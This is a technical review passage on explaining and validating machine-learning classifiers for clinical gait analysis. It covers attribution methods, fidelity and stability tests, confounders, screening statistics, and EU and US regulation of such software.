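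$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the value of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, $z_k$ is the total input to neuron $k$, and $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$.

Suppose a small network has two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, which measure how far the two peaks of a patient's vertical force fall below normal. It has two neurons in the middle and one output:

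$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) = 3, \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) = 1, \quad f = 2h_1 - h_2 = 5$$

With a very small ε, LRP works as follows:

1. The output of 5 is the sum of 6 from $h_1$ and −1 from $h_2$, so these are their relevances.
2. $h_1$ received 2 from the first input and 1 from the second. Its relevance of 6 therefore splits into 4 and 2.
3. $h_2$ received 2 from the first input and −1 from the second, a total of 1. Its relevance of −1 splits into −2 and 1.
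4. The first input's relevance is $4 - 2 = 2$, and the second's is $2 + 1 = 3$.

The two relevances add up to the output. A positive value supports the label and a negative one counts against it. The term ε prevents division by zero when a neuron's inputs cancel, but a large ε also absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 1, each of the two inputs gets a relevance of 1.67, although the network and its output are unchanged.

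SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) adds features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the output, averaged over every possible order. If we treat a missing input as zero, the small network's output is 0 with neither input, 2 with either one alone and 5 with both. Each input therefore adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2.5. Programs often fill in a missing feature with values from other people instead of zero, which can produce physically impossible strides.

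| Method | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, very small ε | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP, ε = 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| SHAP, missing inputs set to zero | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Fall in output when only that input becomes zero | 3 | 3 | |

None of these figures is a miscalculation. The methods define "contribution" differently, so they can disagree even about a network with two inputs.

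LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of one recording and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the classifier's outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of Input Representations for Gait Classification*, applied LIME to classifiers that separated 20 people who had recently had a hip replacement from 27 healthy people. They altered gait curves by replacing whole slices, because changing a single point hardly affects a prediction.

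Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the input. It weights the outputs of the last layer of filters by how strongly the predicted class's score depends on them, then adds them into one map. The map can be coarse. Rind's team used 14 curves of 101 points each and four layers that each halved the length, leaving about six map values per curve.

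### Checking attributions on 194 people

Slijepcevic and colleagues applied LRP to their three force classifiers: the linear support vector machine, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Of the 194 people, 62 were healthy, 37 had hip disorders, 52 had knee disorders and 43 had ankle disorders. They explained only the models that separated healthy people from patients, because a model that performs poorly may be relying on noise.

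Relevance was calculated for each walk's correct label, even if the model had given a different one, and averaged over each group. The maps therefore show what a model generally used to recognise a group, but not why it labelled a particular patient as it did.

The team checked the maps against statistical parametric mapping, which compares two groups at every point of a curve and allows for the similarity of neighbouring points. Most regions with high relevance also differed significantly between patients and controls. In a second check, relevance correlated with the size of the group difference along the curves, at 0.61 with the original data and 0.73 with rescaled data.

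A clinical expert with more than ten years' experience compared the maps for the rescaled data with what is known about walking. Relevance was high when the leg was taking the body's weight and when it was pushing off, two phases that injuries often affect. The expert suggested that people with hip disorders load the leg cautiously to protect the joint, and that a stiff knee changes the forces throughout stance.

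These results make the maps plausible, but neither check tests whether the maps reflect how the model makes its predictions, because the statistical test uses only the recordings and the expert compared the maps with clinical knowledge. Any accurate classifier must use some difference between the groups, so we would expect the maps to agree with the statistical test even if the disorder did not cause that difference. A harder clinical test would be to give several experts the maps without the diagnoses and ask them to name the affected joint.

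### Why rescaling changed the maps

Vertical force is much larger than the horizontal forces, and with the original data, nearly all the relevance was in the vertical force. The team then rescaled each force to run from −1 to 1 and retrained the models. Many parts of the horizontal forces became relevant too, but accuracy did not change significantly.

Slijepcevic and colleagues conclude that rescaling lets the models learn from all three forces, and they recommend it. The result also means that models can reach similar accuracy using different evidence. A relevance map describes only one trained model, so it may leave out much of what distinguishes the disorder.

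Part of the change may come from LRP itself. In a linear model, the ε-rule makes an input's relevance roughly its weight times its value, so an input of zero has no relevance. Suppose a model multiplies the force at one moment by −3, and the force ranges from 0 to 1.2 times body weight. We then rescale the force so that 0 becomes −1 and 1.2 becomes 1. If we change the model's weight to −1.8 and adjust its constant, its outputs stay exactly the same, but the relevance of a zero force changes from 0 to 1.8.

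This might also explain some of the differences between model types. With rescaled data, the support vector machine and the fully connected network gave the most weight to vertical force in the first and last 5 percent of stance, when it is close to zero. The convolutional network's relevance was highest around the peaks. Slijepcevic and colleagues suggest that unsteady balance and measurement noise make the beginning and end of stance more variable. However, they also used a different LRP rule for the convolutional network's inputs, which ignores the input values, so the models may differ less than their relevance maps do.

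The team tested whether the models needed the horizontal forces by setting those forces to zero and retraining. Accuracy changed by −5.0 to +1.2 percentage points, depending on the model and task, and none of the changes was significant. This suggests that the vertical force can largely replace the horizontal ones. It does not show how much the original models relied on the horizontal forces, because the retrained models could have learned to use other information.

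### Plausible maps and confounders

The patients differed from the controls in more than their injuries. The paper reports a walking speed of 4.1 metres per second, which is a running pace, so the unit is presumably kilometres per hour.

| Group | Average age | Average body mass | Average speed | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 36.0 years | 72.3 kg | 4.1 km/h | 45% |
| Hip disorder | 44.2 years | 81.4 kg | 3.7 km/h | 84% |
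| Knee disorder | 43.5 years | 85.6 kg | 3.5 km/h | 71% |
| Ankle disorder | 42.6 years | 91.6 kg | 3.4 km/h | 84% |

Slow walking flattens the peaks of the vertical force and the valley between them, the parts the models used most. The clinical assessment lists slower walking as one reason why loading and push-off change after an injury. A model that detects hip disorders and a model that detects slow walking could therefore have very similar maps, and an expert could find both convincing. Slijepcevic and colleagues acknowledge that speed and body mass can alter the forces independently of a disorder.

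Even a perfectly accurate attribution identifies only the part of the recording that affected the prediction, not what made that part unusual. In Dindorf's study, the healthy people averaged 25 years old and the patients 58, and the researchers accept that age may have influenced their results. *Identification and interpretation of gait analysis features and foot conditions* (Özateş, Yaman and colleagues, 2024) used LIME to list the five most relevant features for each of six foot conditions. Average age by condition ranged from 12 for clubfoot to 59 for a stiff big toe. Children and adults move their feet differently, so some of those features could be signs of age.

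Attributions are much more useful for exposing a misleading signal confined to one part of the input, such as one from a faulty sensor, than one spread over the whole gait cycle, as speed is. Wang and colleagues included a SHAP analysis in their audit of PhysioNet data, but to find out how much the model depended on age and speed, they had to adjust for both and match people by age.

### Whether the explanation matches the model

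Gait researchers rarely measure fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Xiang and colleagues reviewed 31 gait studies that used explanation methods and found only one that reported fidelity.

The review still gave all 31 studies quality scores between 83 and 92 percent. Only one of the 12 items on its checklist covered how well researchers validated the explanations. A study could score zero on that item and still reach 91.7 percent, the highest score any study received. These ratings are therefore little evidence that the explanations were correct.

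One way to measure fidelity is to use the attribution to predict what will happen when we change the input, then run the unchanged model and compare. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula for a measure called infidelity:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is the amount we subtract from the input, $\phi$ is the attribution per unit of input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the changes we try. The first term is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the part in square brackets is the actual fall.

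In the two-input network, the LRP relevances add up exactly to the output, but one of them does not match the effect of removing its input. The first input has a relevance of 2, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 3, so the squared error is 1. The second input has a relevance of 3, and setting it to zero lowers the output by 3, so the error is zero. The infidelity is the average of these two errors, 0.5. The relevance of the first input is wrong as a prediction because removing that input also makes $h_2$ drop to zero, which changes how the network works.

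A simpler check is a deletion test. *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP* (2026) ranks each joint at each moment by its attribution, removes the highest-ranked ones and measures how far the model's confidence drops. A larger drop counts as better fidelity. But deletion can create a movement unlike anything in the training data. Setting the vertical force to zero in mid-stance, for example, implies that the foot left the floor. The model's confidence may then drop because the input is strange, even if the model did not rely on that part of the curve.

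*GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of heart recordings and other signals, scores each explanation method twice. It replaces a section of the signal with neutral values in one test and with a realistic substitute in the other. Gait researchers could do the same, and could also delete random sections of equal length for comparison.

### Two experts and eight patients

Rind and colleagues tested how clinicians respond to explanations. Their program, gaitXplorer, displays a patient's usual gait curves and colours them more strongly where Grad-CAM assigns high relevance. The classifier was trained on data from 257 children with cerebral palsy to assign each affected leg to one of four gait patterns. Two gait experts, with 29 and seven years' experience, examined the results for eight patients. Both co-wrote the paper and helped design the program.

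The experts found the explanations plausible for six of the 16 legs and suspicious for eight, and disagreed about the other two. The researchers had chosen only patients whose left leg the classifier had labelled correctly, but did not tell the experts this. The experts therefore distrusted the explanations of at least some correct labels.

The experts were bothered more when a feature they expected to matter lacked relevance than when an unexpected feature had it. In true equinus, a child walks with the foot pointing down, so they expected the ankle angle to matter most. The classifier relied more on the knee and hip, which were enough to separate this pattern from the other three. A classifier can distinguish between its categories without using all the signs a clinician expects to find. This may be harmless in this dataset, but it could cause errors in a clinic where children with other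 disorders have similar knee and hip movement.

The experts trusted all three explanations for jump gait, which highlighted much larger parts of the curves than the other explanations did. Three legs are a very small sample, but this result suggests that if experts mainly notice missing regions, a method that highlights nearly everything could gain their trust without being more accurate.

Both experts wanted explanations in every clinical gait analysis that uses machine learning. This is useful evidence of their preferences, but the study could not test whether explanations improve their decisions. To test that, researchers would need to show correct and incorrect labels, with and without explanations, to clinicians who had not helped build the program. They would mainly need to find out whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong labels without rejecting more of the correct ones.

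The senior expert first decided on a gait pattern from the curves, ignoring the colours, and only then compared his reasons with the program's explanation. This order is sensible because it makes it harder for a persuasive explanation to influence the first judgement.

### Gait reports written by language models

Coloured curves take training to read, but language models can now describe a recording in plain clinical prose. In *MotionDecipher*, Ma, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on patients at an accredited gait laboratory. The software extracts features such as the largest knee angle during stance, compares them with a normal range, and uses fixed rules to keep those that clinicians usually report. A language model then turns these features into text, using a similar expert description as an example.

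The system takes about two minutes per patient, while experts take four to six hours to analyse the data and draft a report. It scored 0.91 against the experts' reports for 120 patients on a measure of whether each finding matched the right body part and phase of gait. General-purpose language models scored 0.60 to 0.72 when given the processed data directly.

Two gait experts also rated reports without knowing which system had written them, and gave this system's reports the highest scores. Each expert rated different reports, so the study could not measure how closely they agreed. Four of 60 descriptions (6.7 percent) had missing or imprecise statements. If the descriptions are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for this rate is about 3 to 16 percent.

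The system uses the same normal range for patients of all ages, covering one standard deviation on either side of the average of 46 controls. If healthy values are normally distributed, about a third of them fall outside this range at any given point. A report can therefore correctly state that a value is outside the range when nothing is wrong with the patient.

These reports describe the patient's measurements and do not examine a classifier. If a clinic printed one beside a classifier's label, readers could easily assume that its findings were the reasons for the label. In 2020, Slijepcevic and colleagues hoped for written explanations that would attribute a probable knee disorder to "a limited knee extension" in mid-stance. To justify such an explanation, someone would have to change the knee movement in the input and check that the classifier's output changes too.

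### Whether explanations stay the same from walk to walk

An explanation is stable if similar inputs to the same model get similar explanations. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, adds a sensible exception for small input changes that also alter the prediction. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, cites work on eye images in which small input changes made SHAP explanations much less stable.

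Repeated walks are a natural way to test explanations of gait predictions. Horst and colleagues did something close to this in their 2019 study of recognising 57 healthy people by their gait. They applied LRP to all 20 of each person's walks and calculated the coefficient of variation of the relevance values, which is their spread relative to their size. With force data, the coefficient was 0.30 for one convolutional network, 0.31 for the linear support vector machine and 4.31 for a simple linear network.

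Accurate models did not always give stable explanations. With the full set of joint angles, the linear network and the support vector machine both identified everyone correctly, but the coefficient of variation of their explanations was 4.27 for the linear network and 0.56 for the support vector machine. A clinician using the linear network might have seen quite different explanations from one walk to the next, although both predictions were right.

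The experiment only partly answers the clinical question, because all the walks came from one session and the models recognised people instead of diagnosing them. The team also used cross-validation, so models trained on different data classified different walks by the same person. Some of the variation may therefore come from retraining.

In *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease*, Choi, Jo and Jeong (2026) tested whether explanations stay the same when models are retrained. They trained three kinds of network on each of five splits of PhysioNet's Parkinson's recordings, and called a feature stable if it ranked in the top 20 percent in at least a fifth of the runs, or three out of 15. If the rankings were random, a feature would still pass about 60 percent of the time, so passing is weak evidence that the feature matters. The test also does not show whether one patient's explanation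 would change between visits.

Researchers could test this directly by running one fixed diagnostic model on several sessions from the same patients, whose condition had not changed, and counting how often the most relevant region changed while the label stayed the same. They would also need to measure fidelity, because a method that always highlights the knee is perfectly stable but gives the clinician no information about the patient.

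### Should clinics require explanations?

Some researchers cited by Xiang and colleagues warn that post hoc explanations can mislead or falsely reassure clinicians. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly points out that heatmaps can highlight clinically relevant regions that did not drive the prediction. If the explanation looks familiar, a clinician might accept a label they would have questioned on its own.

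The usual reply to criticism of these explanations is that researchers should test them better. This is reasonable, and it implies that an untested explanation should not count in a classifier's favour. Developers can report an explanation's fidelity and stability, and clinicians can form their own opinion before they look at the classifier's prediction.

Critics also argue that explanations may be unnecessary, because people trust human judgement without understanding the brain processes behind it. By the same reasoning, a clinic could trust an opaque classifier if its results held up in thorough tests. Whether the law requires an explanation is a separate question.

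Few gait classifiers have been tested thoroughly. Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed 40 gait studies, and only two used an independent dataset. Even a good trial covers only certain patients and equipment, and an explanation might reveal a fault that the trial missed. That is a good reason to use explanations as an extra check during development, but a much weaker reason to accept them in place of tests on new patients, because a model can have a plausible explanation and still fail in the next clinic.

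The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand directly instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the model would amount to the model itself, she argues, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases.

In gait analysis, using a simpler model may reduce accuracy only slightly. The linear model did about as well as the neural networks in Slijepcevic's data. Özateş and colleagues cite a study of children with cerebral palsy in which traditional methods were more accurate than deep networks and relied more on clinically relevant parts of the recording. Xiang and colleagues describe another cerebral palsy study, with 833 participants, that used a linear method restricted to a small set of joint-angle features, which clinicians can compare directly with the medical literature.

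Even a simple formula can be hard to understand. A linear model of force curves can have 606 weights, and those for neighbouring points may largely cancel. Dindorf and colleagues got their best accuracy, 100 percent, from automatically generated features. One type recorded only whether a curve's standard deviation exceeded a set fraction of its range, which is hard to relate to a patient's movement. Ordinary summaries such as peak angles were easier to interpret and reached 97.4 percent.

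Readable models can also learn shortcuts, but the shortcuts are easier to find. Anyone who reads the pixel rule in the schizophrenia study's decision tree can see that it depends on the camera, without an attribution method or a fidelity test. When a readable model is about as accurate as a neural network, being able to check its rules directly is a strong reason to prefer it.

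## What evidence clinical use requires

How accurate a classifier has to be depends on how the clinic uses its result. A missed case may be serious in a screening programme, where the person might never see a specialist, but less so in a hospital where a surgeon examines every patient anyway. Regulators base most of their requirements on a product's intended use, which is the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it.

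### Which errors matter

| Use | Most harmful error | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Screening people without a diagnosis | Missing patients, or sending many healthy people for tests | Sensitivity in mild cases, and the share of flagged people who are ill |
| Diagnosis | Confusing disorders that look alike | Accuracy among patients with competing diagnoses |
| Choosing surgery | Recommending an operation that harms the patient | Outcomes of patients treated with and without the classifier |
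| Tracking recovery | Mistaking a good or bad day for a real change | Agreement between visits by unchanged patients |

A classifier score that is always 0.3 too high does no harm in tracking recovery, because the error cancels when the clinic subtracts one visit's score from another's. In screening, the same error would push some healthy people over the threshold. Tests that compare patients with healthy volunteers support screening at best, since a clinician making a diagnosis usually knows that something is wrong and wants to know what.

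*GaitScreen*, published in October 2026, has a narrower intended use. It scores each force-plate recording and flags some for a clinician to review first. If clinicians eventually read every recording, a miss only causes a delay. If a clinic used the flags to decide which recordings to leave unread, the same miss could leave a patient without treatment.

### From a balanced study to a real clinic

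GaitScreen's test data contained 588 recordings from patients and 640 from healthy people. The program flagged 82.6 percent of the patients' recordings and 7.7 percent of the others, so about 91 percent of its flags were correct. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on sensitivity ($Se$), specificity ($Sp$) and prevalence ($p$), the share of people who have the disorder:

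$$\text{PPV} = \frac{Se \times p}{Se \times p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)}$$

Suppose clinics with different prevalences each use the program on 1,000 people, with one recording per person.

| Prevalence | Patients flagged | Healthy people flagged | PPV | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (as in the study) | 396 | 40 | 91% | 83 |
| 10% | 83 | 69 | 54% | 17 |
| 5% | 41 | 73 | 36% | 9 |
| 2% | 17 | 76 | 18% | 3 |

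Sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, but the PPV falls because healthy people increasingly outnumber patients. Even a low false-alarm rate then produces many false alarms. A PPV of 18 percent may be acceptable if a flag means a clinician spends two minutes reviewing a recording, but not if it leads to a brain scan and weeks of worry.

The table is probably optimistic for screening, because sensitivity may fall too. GaitScreen's patients were already in rehabilitation, while screening mostly looks for people whose problems nobody has noticed. In the 2025 trial of WiFi sensing, *Gait Disorder Assessment Based on a Large-Scale Clinical Trial*, the system recognised every severe case, 81 percent of moderate cases and 59 percent of mild ones, with a specificity of 85 percent. If prevalence were 10 percent and every case were mild, its PPV would be about 31 percent.

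### Calibration and the choice of threshold

A score is calibrated if it matches how often people with that score have the disorder. Among people who score about 0.8, for example, about 80 percent should have it. GaitScreen's scores for single recordings were well calibrated in the test data, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points between score and observed frequency.

When the researchers averaged each person's scores, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.943 to 0.953, but the calibration gap grew to 17 points. Sensitivity was 95 percent and specificity only 60 percent. The researchers warn against reading the averaged score as a person's risk. A different mix of people probably contributed to the change. The F1 scores for the averaged results are consistent with a group of nine or ten patients for every healthy person, whereas the recordings in the main test were almost evenly divided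 between patients and healthy people.

If patients and healthy people each walk the same way in two clinics, and only the prevalence differs, we can correct a calibrated score using odds (the probability of having the disorder divided by the probability of not having it):

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of the disorder in the new clinic}}{\text{odds of the disorder in the study}}$$

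In a clinic where 10 percent of patients have a gait disorder, a GaitScreen score of 0.9 would then mean a 52 percent chance that a patient has one. A score of 0.528, the program's average threshold, would mean a 12 percent chance.

The best threshold also depends on how harmful each error is. If a missed patient does $R$ times as much harm as a false alarm, the clinic should flag anyone whose probability of having the disorder is above

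$$\frac{1}{1 + R}$$

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the clinic should flag everyone whose probability of having the condition is above 10 percent. Any threshold similarly implies a judgement about relative harm. In GaitScreen's test data, a threshold of 0.528 implies that a miss is slightly less harmful than a false alarm. In a clinic where prevalence is 10 percent, the same threshold implies that a miss is about seven times as harmful. A clinic that copies the published threshold therefore also adopts a judgement about harm that nobody made deliberately.

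The GaitScreen team chose this threshold to maximise an F1 score that weights patients and healthy people equally. They used a separate group of people, so the test recordings did not influence the choice. However, they compared several rules and made the choice after all the data had been collected. A high-sensitivity threshold reduced the share of missed patient recordings from 17.4 to 10.7 percent but produced more false alarms. At a prevalence of 10 percent, the high-sensitivity threshold would find about seven more patients per 1,000 people, and each percentage point of specificity lost would add nine false alarms.

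The researchers describe this high-sensitivity setting as an analysis, not a clinical rule fixed in advance. Stronger evidence would come from a clinic that chose its threshold before testing it on new patients. The clinic would also need to check each patient group separately, because GaitScreen missed knee disorders most often.

### Referring uncertain cases

A clinic can set two thresholds on a classifier's score, accept the label when the score falls outside them, and refer everyone whose score falls between them to a clinician.

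Suppose healthy people's scores average 0 and patients' scores average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold at 1 mislabels 16 percent of people. If the clinic instead refers everyone who scores between 0.5 and 1.5 to a clinician, 24 percent of people are referred and the error rate among the rest falls to 9 percent. Widening the band would reduce errors further, but clinicians would have to assess more people.

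Referring borderline cases to a clinician helps only if the clinician classifies them more accurately than the model does, and these cases may be difficult for clinicians too. The range of scores that triggers referral should also account for variation between repeat recordings of the same person, since people close to a threshold are the most likely to get a different label at their next visit. A range based only on the model's confidence in one recording could be too narrow.

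### How well clinicians judge gait by eye

Clinical use should not require a perfect classifier, because clinicians make errors too. Brunnekreef and colleagues (2005), in *Reliability of videotaped observational gait analysis in patients with orthopedic impairments*, asked raters to score videos of 30 patients. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between raters was about 0.4 for both experienced and inexperienced raters, and 0.54 for two experts. With an ICC of 0.4, two raters who each split the patients at the median would disagree about more than a third of them. These raters all watched the same recordings, so differences in a patient's walking between visits would add to the disagreement.

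The 2025 WiFi trial compared software directly with neurologists. The researchers filmed 72 people at a clinic in Santa Barbara and recorded the WiFi signals at the same time. Seventy neurologists then watched videos of these people and chose among five disorders and "healthy". The researchers counted an answer as correct if it correctly identified the person as healthy or unhealthy, even if the neurologist named the wrong disorder.

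| Method | Unhealthy gait recognised | Healthy gait recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologists watching video | 81.4% | 66.0% | 73.7% |
| Video software | 81.1% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| WiFi software | 83.0% | 85.8% | 84.4% |

Nearly all of the software's advantage came from healthy people, and the design of the survey may explain part of it. Five of the six options were disorders, so a neurologist choosing at random would have identified about 83 percent of unhealthy people as unhealthy and 17 percent of healthy people as healthy. The researchers had also adjusted both programs using data from 12 people from the same clinic, half of them healthy, and they describe no similar practice for the neurologists. With 31 healthy people, the margin of error for the software's result on them is at least 12 percentage points.

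The software may also have done well partly by treating slow walking as unhealthy. This could have worked because its six inputs mostly describe walking speed and the timing and length of steps, and the younger people in the trial were mostly healthy.

The neurologists' first choice of exact diagnosis was right 31 percent of the time on average, and only 9 percent of the time for neuropathy (nerve damage). Neither program attempted this task. Neurologists do not normally diagnose from a short video, which makes these low scores less alarming. The correct answers in this trial came from a doctor who could also use examinations, scans and blood tests. It would be more useful to compare clinicians who have all their usual information with clinicians who have the classifier's answer as well.

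### Gaps in the cerebral palsy and stroke studies

*Machine learning applied to gait analysis data in cerebral palsy and stroke* (Samadi Kohnehshahri, Merlo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 63 studies published up to February 2023. Researchers trained models on labelled data in 31 of them and used algorithms to group patients without labels in the other 32. The reviewers rated about 80 percent of the studies as medium or high quality, but mostly for technical matters, and gave poor scores for clinical relevance.

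Only four of the 63 studies gave a convincing reason for the gait features they used. About 40 percent did not report patients' clinical characteristics, so a clinic could not tell whether its own patients resembled those studied. Twenty-seven percent of the studies had 40 or fewer participants. One study divided 29 people into ten groups, an average of fewer than three per group.

Studies were also often unclear about how they tested their classifiers. Of the 31 studies with labelled data, eight did not clearly define their training and test sets, and seven described them only briefly. Five reported accuracy alone, without sensitivity or specificity. One study that reported 100 percent on its performance measures had randomly split 80 recordings from 40 people into training and test sets, so recordings from the same person could be in both.

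The review also found that no study had tried to check or reduce errors from misplaced markers, from different marker placement at successive visits, or from misjudging when the foot touched the floor. None clearly described how it handled missing data. These problems are routine in a gait laboratory, so a model developed without accounting for them may fail on ordinary recordings.

Samadi Kohnehshahri and colleagues gave the studies their highest marks for "reliability", a term they used broadly to cover matters such as the sample, the data and the choice of performance measures. Their criteria did not include whether a patient would get the same result twice. One reviewer did all the scoring, so another might have rated some studies differently.

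Evidence of benefit in everyday care is even scarcer. *Scoping Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Marker-Based Clinical Gait Analysis* (2025) examined 105 studies and found none that directly evaluated the use of machine-learning results in clinical work. Researchers have mostly studied whether a model can reproduce a label, and much less often whether using the label improves clinical decisions.

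### What reporting guidance asks for

Four sets of guidance cover different stages of studying a classifier. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers about prediction models, and PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the risk of bias in such studies. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small trials in which clinicians use a system with patients.

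| Guidance | Some of what it asks about |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Where the data came from, how the model will be used, how researchers chose thresholds, calibration |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the participants, inputs, diagnoses and analysis could distort the result |
| STARD-AI | How researchers established the true diagnosis, and whether they set cut-offs in advance |
| DECIDE-AI | How clinicians used the system, when they disagreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred |

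These documents help readers find weaknesses, but they do not set a minimum accuracy. A researcher can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still report a classifier that no clinic should use. The documents also do not require studies to include repeat visits or explain individual predictions. A separate guideline, GRRAS (2011), covers studies of reliability and agreement, but it applies only if researchers choose to do such a study.

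GaitScreen cites TRIPOD+AI for the useful principle that researchers should validate a model at the level at which people will use it. Its main results are for single recordings. A clinic treats people, so it would need the accuracy, calibration and threshold for classifying a person rather than a recording.

### European rules

In the European Union, software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A program that helps surgeons choose operations therefore faces stricter requirements than one that only helps detect a limp. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified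 body must assess the product before the manufacturer can sell it.

The EU's AI Act classes medical AI that needs this kind of assessment as high-risk and adds further duties. Developers will have to use sufficiently representative data, state the system's accuracy, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. The original date for high-risk systems in general was 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

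The AI Act and the medical device rules both require, for example, risk management and technical documentation. According to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the European Commission can now limit the AI Act's requirements where product laws already contain similar ones for AI. Developers therefore cannot yet be sure exactly which duties will apply to a gait classifier in 2028, but in December 2026 they have to meet the medical device rules.

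### US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from intended use. In a warning letter about gait software, *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025), the agency objected to a company that had advertised AI screening for people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and other disorders. Equipment that only measures exercise is normally exempt from review before sale, but FDA told the company that the exemption did not apply because screening and diagnosis go beyond measuring exercise.

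The second company had registered a phone app as exercise-measuring equipment, but its website offered gait and balance tests for a quick "pre-diagnosis" and for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. In its letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025), FDA told the company that it needed a review before selling the app for these purposes. FDA also objected to the words "FDA Approved" in the app stores, because it had not approved the app. Neither letter reports any test of the software's accuracy, and the companies' claims were enough to make review necessary.

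Companies usually seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New or riskier products go through other types of review. The FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions in early 2026, but it had not yet issued the comprehensive new AI policy that some developers hoped for, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026).

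### Repeat agreement and explanations in the rules

Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule that a classifier must give an unchanged patient the same label on two visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest by requiring manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. A manufacturer might claim repeatability because its program gives the same answer whenever it processes the same file, but that is easy to achieve and doesn't show whether the label would stay the same if the patient walked slightly differently next week. An assessor could ask for more evidence, especially for a product that tracks recovery, but the regulation gives no figure for agreement between visits.

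On 31 August 2026, FDA published *WearGait-PD Longitudinal* (2026), a dataset of wearable-sensor recordings from people with Parkinson's disease over several sessions. Developers could use it to measure how often a fixed classifier changes a person's label between sessions, though they would have to account for medication and real changes in the disease. FDA does not require this test.

The AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include, where applicable, information that helps users interpret its output, but it does not require a faithful explanation of every prediction. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions. That right applies to a separate list of uses, such as employment and access to essential services, and would not normally cover a gait classifier sold as a medical device.

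In the US, the FDA does not regulate some decision-support software if clinicians can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. Congress did not extend this exemption to software that analyses a pattern or signal from a measuring device, so a classifier that uses data from force plates or motion sensors is still a medical device even if clinicians can review the reasons for its output.

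### Two cleared products

Two products that FDA has allowed onto the market are similar to gait classifiers, but neither diagnoses a gait disorder. One, the Canary Tibial Extension, is a part of an artificial knee with sensors that record how the patient walks after surgery. According to the FDA record copied by Innolitics, the product is not meant to guide treatment decisions, and nobody has shown that its movement data help patients. A surgeon who used the data to plan treatment would be going beyond the company's evidence.

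The other is an Apple Watch app for people who already have Parkinson's disease. It uses machine-learning models to detect tremor, slowness and involuntary movements, and gives results every 15 minutes, according to the record at Innolitics. The company compared the app's results with the majority view of a panel of specialists, and the clinical data came from 36 people, according to another copy of the record there. If such an app were right about 90 percent of 36 people, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. This is some evidence that the app can detect symptoms, but not that patients do better when their doctors use it.

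Few AI devices seem to have stronger evidence. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide, describes a review of 691 FDA-cleared devices. The review found randomised trial data cited for only 1.6 percent of them and patients' health outcomes reported for fewer than 1 percent.

Clinics also need to distinguish clearance from registration. OneStep's *Better outcomes start with objective data* advertises a smartphone gait app as "FDA-registered". Registration puts a company and its products on FDA's list, but it does not mean the agency has reviewed the products' accuracy. SeniorLife had also registered its app. Before buying a product, a clinic should read the exact use that FDA cleared and find out which patients the company tested.

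### Monitoring after release

A classifier can become less accurate after a clinic buys new force plates, updates its software or starts seeing different patients. EU rules require manufacturers to collect information about their devices in use and report serious incidents. Manufacturers must also update a safety report at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for higher classes. US manufacturers must investigate complaints and report certain harms and malfunctions to the FDA.

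Both warning letters criticised companies for having no proper procedure for handling complaints. SeniorLife had received a complaint about a camera that stayed in portrait mode when the user turned the phone sideways, and FDA could not tell whether the company had properly looked for the cause. The letter does not mention any wrong patient results, but a camera fault in gait software could change the measurements. The review cited by IntuitionLabs found that companies had recalled 5.8 percent of the 691 devices, mostly because of software problems.

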